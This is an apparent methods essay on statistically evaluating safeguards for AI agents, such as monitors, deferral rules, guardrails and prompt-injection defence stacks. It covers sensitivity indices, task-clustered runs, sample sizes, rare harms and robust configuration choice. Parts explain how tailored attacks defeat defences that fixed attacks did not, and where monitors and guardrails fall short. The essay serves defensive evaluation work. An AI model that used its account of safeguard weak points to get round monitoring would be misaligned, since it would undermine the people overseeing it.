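Sobol's decomposition requires independent settings, and forbidden combinations break that requirement. The control-room simulator has some forbidden combinations. For example, it does not start if the two-person check is on without the layer that classifies actions. An experimenter who made each of the ten guardrails a separate factor would have to avoid these combinations.

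Take again a monitor and a rule that defers what the monitor flags, with three possible configurations. Suppose the unsafe-outcome rate is 40 per cent with neither, 30 per cent with the monitor alone and 10 per cent with both, and give each configuration equal weight. The formulas give:

| Factor | First-order | Total | Shapley effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Deferral rule | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

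The first-order indices add up to 1.46, and each total index is smaller than the first-order index it should contain. Whenever the deferral rule is on, the monitor is on too, so each factor's first-order index includes some of the other's effect. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) states that when inputs are dependent, the indices no longer split into individual and interaction effects.

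Shapley effects correct how we divide the variance among the settings. They apply the Shapley value to variance instead of to the response itself, an idea that *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) traces to Art Owen's work in 2014. Let val(u) = Var(E[y | x_u])/Var(y), the share of variance explained by knowing the settings in the set u. A setting's Shapley effect is the increase in val when we learn that setting, averaged over every order in which we could learn the settings. For the monitor, learning it first adds 0.57 and learning it second adds 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, so its Shapley effect is their average, 0.34.

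Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. According to *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020), they keep their meaning even when the range of possible inputs has holes, as it does when some combinations are forbidden. When the factors are independent, each factor's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. For the control room, before removing noise, this gives 0.60 for the scenario, 0.21 for the advisor and 0.19 for the guardrails.

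The equal split is a convention, though. If the monitor alone left the rate at 40 per cent, it would still get a Shapley effect of 0.125, because the deferral rule never runs without it. An operator deciding whether to remove the monitor would learn more from the three rates than from its Shapley effect.

### Rare harms and the direction of effects

Variance gives little weight to rare events. Suppose the response is the share of runs with any unsafe outcome, and two independent on/off settings affect it. One raises the rate of minor failures from 20 to 30 per cent and contributes (10/2)² = 25 squared percentage points of variance. The other raises the rate of a catastrophic failure from 0 to 0.1 per cent and contributes 0.0025, ten thousand times less. An analysis of the combined rate would rank the second setting last. The experimenter needs to treat severe harm as a separate response and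 collect enough runs to observe it.

For responses on a scale, such as delay, some measures capture more than the variance. Quantile-oriented indices describe a chosen point in the distribution, such as the delay that only 5 per cent of runs exceed. The delta index, which Francom and Nachtsheim also review, measures how far the whole distribution of the response shifts when one setting is fixed. In their example, it swapped the ranks of the second and third most important inputs. It would not help with a yes-or-no outcome, because the rate fully describes that outcome's distribution. For single sessions in the control room, the advisor's delta index is only 0.014, half the advisor's small main effect, so the index would miss the interactions completely.

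These indices also don't show whether a factor raises or lowers the score. In *More Is Not Always Better*, planning has the second-largest first-order index of the five components, 0.04, but it lowers the score. The study's ordinary Shapley values do show direction, because they divide up the score instead of its variance. They are +0.177 for tool use and −0.029 for planning. A signed average can still hide opposite effects, as it does for the advisor, so a high total index is a reason to look at the individual cells before deciding whether to keep a safeguard. The scenario has the highest total index of the three factors in the original experiment. Since operators can't choose the scenario, any later comparison of safeguards has to cover both the steady plant and the leak.

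## How many runs a comparison needs, and how to analyse them

*DefenseComposer* tested each configuration with 240 attacked runs, using six kinds of attack on each of 40 tasks. If an agent tends to be safe on some tasks and unsafe on others, a sixth run on the same task adds little information to the first five. An analysis that treats all 240 runs as independent will then overstate the precision of the results.

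Suppose an experiment has n tasks with T runs each. Let σ_b² be the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between repeats of the same task. The overall rate then has variance

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Extra repeats shrink only the second term. The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. The nT runs tell us as much about the overall rate as

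nT/(1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent runs would. For 240 runs on 40 tasks and an unsafe-outcome rate of 20 per cent:

| Intraclass correlation | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error of the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 240 | 2.6 points |
| 0.3 | 96 | 4.1 points |
| 0.5 | 69 | 4.8 points |
| 0.78 | 49 | 5.7 points |
| 1 | 40 | 6.3 points |

The six runs on each *DefenseComposer* task used different attacks, so they were probably less alike than exact repeats would be, but the overall rates don't show by how much.

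Under the formula, new tasks also reduce the standard error more than extra repeats do. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs in total, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. A simpler formula earlier in the paper divides by the total number of runs, so its result is the same for both plans.

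### How much identical runs differ

Measured intraclass correlations vary widely. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks and found a correlation of 0.78. Most tasks hardly varied, but the agent passed 24 tasks at least once and only 12 of those every time. They also ran five agents five times on 50 of the tasks, and 18 to 46 per cent of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. On Terminal-Bench, with newer agents such as Claude Fable 5.1, the range was 27 to 42 per cent.

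These measures of instability also vary from one set of runs to another. Sonnet's results varied on 25 per cent of the 87 tasks in one set, but on 46 per cent of a random sample of 50 of those tasks in another. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding configuration five times, and 16 of its 32 test points switched between pass and fail.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) has the most extensive data, from 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which each agent attempted all 500 tasks ten times. An agent's best and worst passes through the tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not remove the variation. With typical noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 passes per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

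Those numbers treat the 500 tasks as fixed. They are enough to show whether one agent beats another on SWE-bench Verified, but they leave out σ_b²/n, the part of the uncertainty that matters when generalising to other tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* ran each pairing 52 times on only one coding task, so it can describe variation on that task very well but can't estimate variation between tasks.

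*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* looked at variation between configurations instead, testing 432 combinations of agent settings on each of four scientific tasks, with five runs per combination. In 42 per cent of cases, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between repeat runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9 per cent of the variance in scores, so a single run has a reliability of 0.46. Averaging five runs raises the reliability to 5 × 0.46/(1 + 4 × 0.46) = 0.81, which fits the paper's advice to use about five.

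### When every configuration gets the same tasks

Pairing changes the calculation, because a task that is dangerous in every configuration no longer adds to the uncertainty about their difference. What matters is how much the safeguard's effect varies from task to task. If σ_e² is the variance of that effect, and each task has T runs in each cell of a 2 × 2 test, the main effect has variance

σ_e²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

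Suppose a safeguard lowers the unsafe-outcome rate by 50 points on one task in five and does nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 10 points, and the effect's standard deviation between tasks is 20 points. With 40 tasks, six runs per cell, rates near 20 per cent and ρ = 0.5, the standard errors are:

| Assumption | Standard error of the main effect |
| --- | --- |
| All runs are independent | 2.6 points |
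| Same tasks, same effect on every task | 1.8 points |
| Same tasks, effect on one task in five | 3.7 points |

Ignoring the tasks can therefore make the standard error too large or too small. In the last row, only adding more tasks can bring the standard error below 3.2 points, however many times each task is repeated.

### A logistic model with task effects

A mixed model estimates these sources of variation together. For two safeguards, A and B, coded −1 when off and +1 when on, a logistic version for task t is

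log-odds of harm = β₀ + β_A x_A + β_B x_B + β_AB x_A x_B + u_t + a_t x_A + b_t x_B + c_t x_A x_B

The β terms are the usual average, main effects and interaction. The other terms vary by task. u_t is how dangerous the task is, and a_t, b_t and c_t are how far the safeguards' effects and their interaction on that task differ from the average. The model treats these task terms as random draws from normal distributions with mean zero and estimates their variances. Alotaibi and Ahmed's model of request difficulty is a simpler version with only u.

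Leaving out a_t, b_t and c_t makes the model easier to fit, but assumes that each safeguard shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every task. If the shifts vary between tasks, the standard errors for the safeguards will usually be too small.

The coefficients also describe changes on a given task rather than changes in the overall rate. If u_t has a standard deviation of 2, a safeguard that lowers the log-odds by 1.0 on every task lowers the log-odds of the overall rate by only about 0.65. To report a result in percentage points, the experimenter should predict each cell's probability, average over tasks, and calculate the effects from those averages.

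With few tasks or few unsafe outcomes, software often can't estimate all these variances. A much simpler method, if the experiment is balanced, is to calculate the interaction for each task from its four rates and then average the results. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the per-task interactions divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks. Another option is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws tasks at random, keeping all of each task's runs together, and recalculates the result each time. Both methods need a reasonable number of tasks, and 40 is much safer than 10.

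### Sample sizes for a 2 × 2 test

Consider a test of two safeguards with unsafe-outcome rates near 20 per cent. Each run has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the 5 per cent level, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. (The significance threshold accounts for 1.96 of this and the power for 0.84.)

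With n independent runs per cell, a main effect has variance 0.16/n. Detecting an average effect of 10 points requires a standard error of 10/2.8 = 3.6 points, or about 126 runs per cell. The difference between two effects, such as the monitor's effect with and without deferral, has variance 0.64/n, so it needs four times as many runs for the same precision.

| Effect to detect | Runs per cell | Total runs |
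| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-point average effect | 126 | 504 |
| 10-point difference between two effects | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| 5-point difference between two effects | about 2,000 | about 8,000 |

A plan should state whether it halves interactions. Yates did, partly to give them the same precision as main effects, according to Walwyn and colleagues. A "10-point interaction" requires 126 runs per cell by Yates's definition, but about 500 if the 10 points are the unhalved difference.

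Power also depends on how an experimenter spreads the 126 runs in each cell over tasks. For the safeguard that works on one task in five, again with ρ = 0.5, running 126 tasks once each gives about 90 per cent power to detect the 10-point average effect. Running 21 tasks six times each gives only about 50 per cent.

The same arithmetic can be used to judge finished experiments. In Lee and colleagues' control-room grid, each effect had a standard error of at least 3.4 points, so the grid had 80 per cent power only for effects of about 9.5 points or more. If the true interaction between guardrails and advisor is the 6.9 points they observed, an identical experiment would detect it only about half the time.

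### The "16 times" rule

In a balanced experiment, estimating an interaction half as large as a main effect takes 16 times the sample needed to estimate the main effect with the same power (Gelman, 2023, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*). The interaction is a difference between two effects, and its estimate has twice the standard error of the main effect's. At half the size, its ratio to its standard error is therefore a quarter of the main effect's. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, recovering the same power takes 4² = 16 times the sample.

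The second step is an assumption about the subject, and the factor changes with it:

| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Main effect | Difference | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |

The factor also depends on what "main effect" means. It can mean a safeguard's effect with the other safeguard off, as in software that codes "off" as 0. Estimating that effect uses only half the data, so the factor falls to 8 for a difference half as large as the effect.

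Gelman has in mind fields such as psychology and medicine, where a treatment usually works in the same direction for everyone. That is doubtful for safeguards. In the control room, the advisor's main effect was −2.8 points and its interaction with the scenario was 11.1 by Yates's definition, four times as large in magnitude. If those are the true values, Gelman's rule is reversed, and estimating the interaction takes one sixteenth of the sample needed to estimate the main effect.

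If one safeguard makes another redundant, the interaction between them is as large as the effect that is lost. Suppose an experimenter tests a monitor on its own, with enough runs for 80 per cent power, then repeats the test with and without a second safeguard that makes the monitor redundant. With the same number of runs per cell, the power to detect the interaction is 51 per cent, according to Data Colada, a blog on research methods. If the second safeguard removes only 70 per cent of the monitor's effect, reaching 80 per cent power takes four times as many runs per cell as in the first test.

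The rule is still useful for smaller interactions. An experiment with 80 per cent power for a main effect has only 10 per cent power for an interaction half as large. Gelman also shows that the interaction estimates that reach significance in such an experiment are, on average, more than three times too large. An experimenter who planned only for main effects should treat a surprising interaction as a result to retest.

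### When unsafe outcomes are rare

If N independent runs produce no unsafe outcome, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the rate p at which a clean record would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

If none of N runs is unsafe, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the unsafe rate is roughly 3/N, or 1.2 per cent for 240 runs. If one of 240 runs is unsafe, the observed rate is 0.4 per cent and the upper limit is about 2.0 per cent. In *DefenseComposer*, the attack success rate was zero for the four-safeguard stack and 0.4 per cent for the two-safeguard stack. This is a difference of one run, which is too small to show that the larger stack is safer.

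Clustering raises the upper limit on the true rate. If all six runs on each task always ended the same way, 240 clean runs would amount to 40 observations, and the limit would be 7.2 per cent.

Measuring low rates of unsafe outcomes takes very large experiments. Showing that a rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 independent runs with no unsafe outcomes. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent takes about 4,300 runs of each configuration.

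A cell with no unsafe outcomes is also a problem for logistic regression, because the best-fitting coefficient may be infinite. Some software will then report a very large coefficient with an even larger standard error. Penalised regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, gives finite estimates, but they depend on the strength of the penalty. It is better to report the counts and their upper limits beside any model. Harder test cases help more than a more sophisticated analysis, as with other floor effects.

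### Testing many effects

Choosing the best of many configurations adds another source of error. If all 66 configurations in *DefenseComposer* had a true attack success rate of 1 per cent, about six would show no successful attacks in 240 independent runs by chance. An operator who picked one of those six for its perfect record would get a configuration no safer than the rest.

Tests of effects have the same problem, as the control-room grid showed, and it grows with the number of effects. A four-safeguard factorial has 15 effects, and testing each at the 5 per cent level can raise the chance of at least one false positive to 54 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but can detect more effects. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at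 the first p-value above its threshold.

The seven effects in the control room, with a standard error of 3.4 points, give:

| Effect | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | 0.00004 | 0.0071 | Significant |
| Scenario × advisor | 0.001 | 0.0083 | Significant |
| Guardrails | 0.04 | 0.010 | Stop here |

The guardrails' main effect and their interaction with the advisor both looked significant before correction, but neither is significant after it. With the standard error of 4.9 that allows for clustering by attack strategy, only the scenario's effect would be significant. I would still want a follow-up on the advisor, because missing an interaction of that size could be harmful.

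Holm's method is quite strict for a screen, whose purpose is to decide what to study next. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. It suits an operator who can accept following up a few false leads. It also helps to name one or two main questions before the experiment starts and label everything else exploratory.

### Half-normal plots

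Some experiments run each configuration only once. One example is *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which crossed six factors, including the coding agent and its reasoning effort, to make 144 configurations. The paper leaves repeated runs to future work.

The half-normal plot, which Cuthbert Daniel proposed in 1959, lets an experimenter judge effects without repeated runs, as Lenth's method does. The experimenter sorts the m estimated effects by absolute size and plots each against the size expected for its rank if all the effects were noise with a standard error of 1. For the i-th smallest effect, this expected size is the value that a fraction (i − 0.5)/m of such noise would fall below in absolute size. Effects that are only noise lie near a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to their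 standard error. Large real effects lie well above the line.

Both methods rely on most effects being close to zero. The 15 effects on benign completion from *DefenseComposer*'s four-defence stack show what happens when they aren't. These are some of the points:

| Rank | Effect | Size, in points | Half-normal score | Size divided by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Spotlighting × PromptArmor | 4.4 | 0.48 | 9 |
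| 8 | PromptArmor × TaskShield | 6.9 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 11 | TaskShield × CommandSans | 12.5 | 1.04 | 12 |
| 13 | Spotlighting | 18.1 | 1.38 | 13 |
| 15 | CommandSans | 28.1 | 2.13 | 13 |

The ratios are nearly constant, so the points lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 11 or 12. Each cell contains 40 runs, which puts the standard error at about 3.5 points, and seven effects are at least twice that size. Someone who had only the plot would conclude that none of the defences has a clear effect, because so many real effects make the slope much larger than the noise it is meant to estimate. Repeating at least some configurations is safer than relying on the plot.

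### Showing that a difference is small

An operator who wants to drop an expensive monitor needs evidence that dropping it does little harm, which an equivalence test can provide. The experimenter sets a margin in advance, such as ±2 points, and declares two configurations equivalent only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within it. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one against each end of the margin. A non-significant result from an ordinary significance test is not enough, since a small experiment can miss a large effect.

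In the 2 × 2 example with rates near 20 per cent, the test needs about 3,400 runs per cell to have 80 per cent power to show that a main effect lies within ±2 points, even if the true effect is zero. That is 27 times the 126 runs per cell needed to detect a 10-point effect. About 2,500 runs per cell are enough if the operator only needs to show that dropping the monitor doesn't raise the unsafe-outcome rate by 2 points or more.

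The margin also has to suit how often the harm occurs. An increase of 2 percentage points is fairly small when the rate is 20 per cent, but it would triple a rate of 1 per cent.

### A preregistered study of task scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used several of these methods in one large experiment. It compared task scaffolds, which organise how a model works through a question, not the protective scaffolds that surround an agent. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the refusal of harmless requests. Each model worked in four configurations:

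- a direct call to the model
- ReAct, in which the model reasons and can call simple tools
- a two-agent setup, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer
- map-reduce, which splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers

Gringras registered the hypotheses, margins and main analysis before collecting data. Software removed traces of the scaffold from responses before scoring. This mattered mainly for the fifth of responses that a language model judged, since fixed rules scored the rest. The analysis used 60,112 of the 62,808 responses. Of the 2,696 excluded, 2,000 came from the wrong version of Gemini.

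The same 2,617 questions appeared in every configuration, so Gringras clustered the standard errors by question. Gringras had registered a mixed logistic model with a random effect for each question, and the paper lists the change as a departure from that plan.

| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from a direct call | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
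| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Two agents | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

All three changes are significant after Holm's correction. ReAct and the two-agent setup also pass the equivalence test with a margin of ±2 points, so their effects are probably real but too small to matter on average.

Much of the map-reduce loss appears to come from a change in the question's format. Three of the benchmarks are mostly or entirely multiple-choice, and after a question was split, the separate calls usually received it without the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 bias and truthfulness questions, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 91 per cent of the loss, DeepSeek V3.2 66 per cent, Mistral Large 2 63 per cent and GPT-5.2 40 per cent, but Llama 4 recovered none. The new prompts also included an instruction to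 consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery.

Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to build the evaluation software, which is a possible source of bias. Without its results, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points.

Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5 per cent of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5 per cent is largely the 7.3-point loss expressed as a share of variance, so it does not show that scaffolds hardly matter. The four average rates in the table have a variance of about 9 squared percentage points, while a single yes-or-no response has a variance of about 1,940. Even a substantial loss in one of four configurations therefore explains less than half a per cent of the variance in responses.

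The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the pooled rate of safe responses by only 0.4 points, but it lowered the rate by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

The critic in the two-agent setup is the study's closest thing to a safeguard, because it was told to look for unsafe, biased or incorrect answers. With the critic, accuracy on bias questions rose from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent when the passage didn't give the answer, but fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when it did.

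## Choosing a configuration that holds up across models, tasks and adversaries

An operator deploys one configuration, but the tasks change, providers update their models and attackers try new attacks. Manufacturers have a similar problem, since they can't control how customers use a product. In the 1980s the engineer Genichi Taguchi popularised an approach called robust parameter design. The experimenter separates the settings the operator controls from noise factors, such as the task, the model version and the type of attack, and looks for settings that work well across the whole range of noise.

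### Crossing settings with noise factors

Taguchi's experiments run every entry in a list of control settings under every entry in a list of noise conditions. *Robust optimization Design of a New Combined Median Barrier* (2021) tested each of nine versions of a road barrier under four combinations of vehicle speed and mass, for 36 experiments.

The control-room grid also fits this layout. Lee and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as GPT-5.4-mini, so each of the four safeguard configurations faced four combinations of model and scenario. The unsafe-outcome rates, in per cent, were:

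| Configuration | GPT, steady | GPT, leak | Claude, steady | Claude, leak | Average | Range | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 26.4 | 23.6 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 40.8 |
| Guardrails only | 20.8 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 31.9 | 23.6 | 44.4 |
| Advisor only | 18.1 | 40.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 22.2 | 40.3 |
| Both | 1.4 | 29.2 | 43.1 | 33.3 | 26.8 | 41.7 | 43.1 |

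The configuration with both protections has the lowest average, the one with neither has the smallest range, and the one with only the advisor has the lowest worst case. A small range is a poor goal by itself, because a scaffold that fails equally often everywhere would score perfectly. Taguchi combined average and spread in a signal-to-noise ratio. For a response that should be low, the ratio is −10 log₁₀ of the average squared response, and here it favours having both protections. According to *Observational Data-Driven Modeling and Optimization of Manufacturing Processes* (2017), statisticians largely moved to fitting regression models instead. One common approach is to model the average and the spread separately, which lets the operator see the trade-off between them.

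The results in the sixteen cells aren't enough to choose a configuration. Each rate has a standard error of up to 6 points, so the four worst cases are indistinguishable. The best average is 4.5 points better than the next, and that difference has a standard error of 3.6 points. The right criterion also depends on how often each condition occurs. If GPT-5.4-mini runs the plant and leaks occur in one session out of 20, the expected rate is 2.8 per cent with both protections and 26.3 per cent with neither.

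Robust parameter design works only if some control setting changes the effect of a noise factor, as *Targeted Variance Reduction* (2024) points out. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (2023) puts this in regression form: choose the control settings that bring the noise factors' coefficients close to zero. For GPT-5.4-mini, the effect of a leak in percentage points is

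13.9 + 11.1a + 4.2g − 1.4ag

where a and g are +1 when the advisor and the guardrails are on, and −1 when they are off. This gives −2.8 points with neither and +27.8 with both. Without the last three terms, a leak would add 13.9 points under every configuration, and no choice of safeguards could change that.

Testing sixteen configurations under each of eight noise conditions takes 128 cells. The experimenter can use fewer by putting control and noise factors into one fractional factorial, but must then keep the interactions between the two kinds of factor from being confounded with other effects. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) used Taguchi's methods to configure software and lists among their assumptions that interactions of three or more factors seldom matter. *DefenseComposer* reports three-way interactions of up to 10 points, which makes this assumption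 doubtful for safeguards.

### The same safeguards with different models

The guardrails in the control room lowered the unsafe-outcome rate by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues conclude that one cannot certify guardrails independently of the model they surround. That is sensible advice, but these two figures are weak evidence for it. Even if all sessions were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would be about −14 to 0 for GPT-5.4-mini and −6 to +10 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two effects differ by 9 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +19.5. The guardrails could easily help both models, or help them equally.

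Lee and colleagues consider their result for the safety advisor more important. In the steady plant with guardrails on, the advisor lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate by 19.4 points and raised Claude's by 9.8. The difference between the models is about three standard errors, but it is one of four such comparisons in the grid. In the other three, the advisor lowered Claude's rate, by 4.9, 7.5 and 11.1 points. Averaged over all four, it lowered the two models' rates by nearly the same amount, 3.4 points for Claude and 2.8 for GPT-5.4-mini.

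The comparison between GPT and Claude is also confounded, because every role in the control room, including the advisor, runs on the same model. Switching models therefore replaces both the agents and one of their safeguards. The safeguard appears to matter, since the logs show that the Claude advisor approved many requests that the GPT advisor rejected. Testing all four combinations of operator model and advisor model would separate the two effects.

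In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models, and unsafe-outcome rates ranged from 8.7 to 12.1 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, although its overall rate in the grid was higher than GPT-5.4-mini's (37.5 against 23.7 per cent). The two models' replay results differ by only four sessions, so the reversal mainly shows that the grid's ranking doesn't carry over to fixed attacks.

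Of the 149 replayed attacks, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues describe the models' failures as nearly disjoint, but the overlap is close to what it would be if the models failed independently. At their observed failure rates, about 55 attacks would then defeat at least one model, and almost certainly none would defeat all four.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested three guardrails from their own product with four agent models on 400 tool-use scenarios. One guardrail checks the agent's text before allowing tools to run. Another checks each proposed tool call, and a third does the same but lets the agent revise a blocked plan. The rates of unsafe tool use, in per cent, were:

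| Guardrail | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Text check | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Tool-call check | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Tool-call check with revision | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

All three guardrails lowered the rate of unsafe runs for all four models, but the best guardrail varied by model. The text check did best with Claude, which Verma and colleagues attribute to Claude's tendency not to call a tool when it has refused in words. Every rate is a multiple of 0.4 per cent, which suggests about 250 scored runs per cell instead of 400, and the published p-values are also consistent with 250. If so, Claude had 6 unsafe runs with the text check and 17 with the tool-call check.

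An operator who gave each model its best guardrail would get an average of 6.0 per cent, compared with 7.1 for the last row of the table. Even that small gain is optimistic, because it comes from choosing the best guardrails and scoring them on the same data. Using one reasonably good guardrail for all four models is therefore only slightly worse here.

Two other studies suggest that the kind of task matters as well as the model. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail raised the scores of all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that blocks actions whose predicted consequences look harmful. On digital office work, it raised a safety score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. On household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose by 12.6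 points for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell by 0.6 to 7.1 points for the other three. The guardrail would have seemed robust in an experiment that varied the model but used only office work.

### Why an adversary is not ordinary noise

An ordinary noise factor behaves the same way under every configuration, so it makes sense to average over it. Coolant leaks, for example, don't become more common because the operator has added an advisor. An attacker, however, reacts to the configuration and looks for whatever works against it.

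Suppose three kinds of attack succeed in 0, 0 and 20 per cent of runs against one scaffold, and in 8 per cent each against another. The first scaffold has the better average, 6.7 against 8 per cent. But an attacker who learns which kind works will succeed 20 per cent of the time against the first and 8 per cent against the second. For a configuration x, the relevant quantity is therefore

worst rate(x) = maximum of rate(x, attack), over the attacks found with a given effort

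and the operator wants the configuration for which this maximum is smallest. In tests by Chen and colleagues, three stacks that had let through 0.0 to 0.4 per cent of fixed attacks let through 8 to 11 per cent of attacks tailored to each stack.

Testers have to put equal effort into attacking every configuration. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 64 per cent chance in fifty. A scaffold that testers attacked more would look worse for that reason alone. Equal effort means the same number of attempts, the same information about the scaffold, and the same attacking model or the same hours of skilled work. The measured success rate of the strongest attack is also partly due to luck, so the experimenter should run that attack again and report the rate from the new runs.

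Fixed attacks are still useful early on because they allow paired comparisons of many configurations. However, they are written with a particular target in mind. Lee and colleagues warn that their recorded attacks may favour the weak points of the model they were partly written against. Chen and colleagues recommend first comparing a stack with its smaller versions on matched benign tasks and fixed attacks, then testing the complete stack against tailored attacks. The tailored attacks can change the ranking, so it is worth testing several finalists against them.

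### A limit on harm, then completion and cost

Few operators can say how many finished tasks would make up for one leaked password. They can avoid the question by setting a limit on the unsafe-outcome rate and comparing task completion and cost only among the configurations that meet it.

It helps to see what different limits would cost. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The configurations that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier. For benign completion and attack success, the frontier of the 66 configurations in *DefenseComposer* is:

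| Defences | Benign completion | Attack success | Tokens, relative to no defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard and ToolFilter | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.71 |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| Delimiters and CommandSans | 82.5% | 2.1% | 2.83 |
| Delimiters | 92.5% | 11.2% | 1.29 |

PIGuard blocks text that looks like a planted instruction. Another pair, PIGuard and TaskShield, ties with the first row but uses three times as many tokens. Each remaining configuration, including the undefended agent and every stack of three or four defences, is dominated by at least one of the four rows and is therefore off this frontier.

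The operator would choose Delimiters and ToolFilter with a limit of 1 per cent, and Delimiters and CommandSans with a limit of 3 per cent. The second pair completes only two more of the 40 tasks, a gain of 5 percentage points, and uses nearly five times as many tokens. Token use can matter more in other settings. The guardrail that Zhao and colleagues tested used 6.3 times as many tokens on office work as an agent without it.

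Adding token use as a third measure puts more stacks on the frontier. ToolFilter by itself joins the frontier because it uses the fewest tokens, although it completes only 52.5 per cent of benign tasks.

The limit should apply to the upper end of the margin of error. By that standard, none of the 66 configurations has met a 1 per cent limit, since even after 240 clean runs the upper end is 1.2 per cent. If a configuration's true rate is 0.4 per cent, the operator needs about 1,200 independent runs for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate is below 1 per cent.

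The frontier also depends on the agent model. Combining Delimiters with ToolFilter lowered benign task completion by 2.5 points on Gemini-2.5-Flash, but by 15 points on both Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On all three models, agents with this pair still completed more benign tasks than agents with either of the other two stacks that Chen and colleagues tested, so the ranking was more consistent than the size of the loss.

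### Choosing among finalists

Suppose four configurations meet the limit and the operator wants the one with the highest benign completion rate. Simulation researchers call this problem ranking and selection. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) divides the methods into two groups. Fixed-precision methods continue until they can guarantee a chosen probability of picking the best option. Fixed-budget methods allocate a set number of runs as usefully as possible.

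A fixed-precision guarantee usually needs an indifference zone, δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. Without one, two nearly equal configurations could keep the experiment going almost indefinitely. In 1954 Robert Bechhofer worked out the sample size for options with the same known variance σ²:

n = 2h²σ²/δ², rounded up

where h depends on the number of options and the guarantee. For four configurations and a 95 per cent guarantee, h is about 2.06. If completion rates are near 75 per cent and δ is 2 points, each configuration needs nearly 4,000 independent runs, or 16,000 in total.

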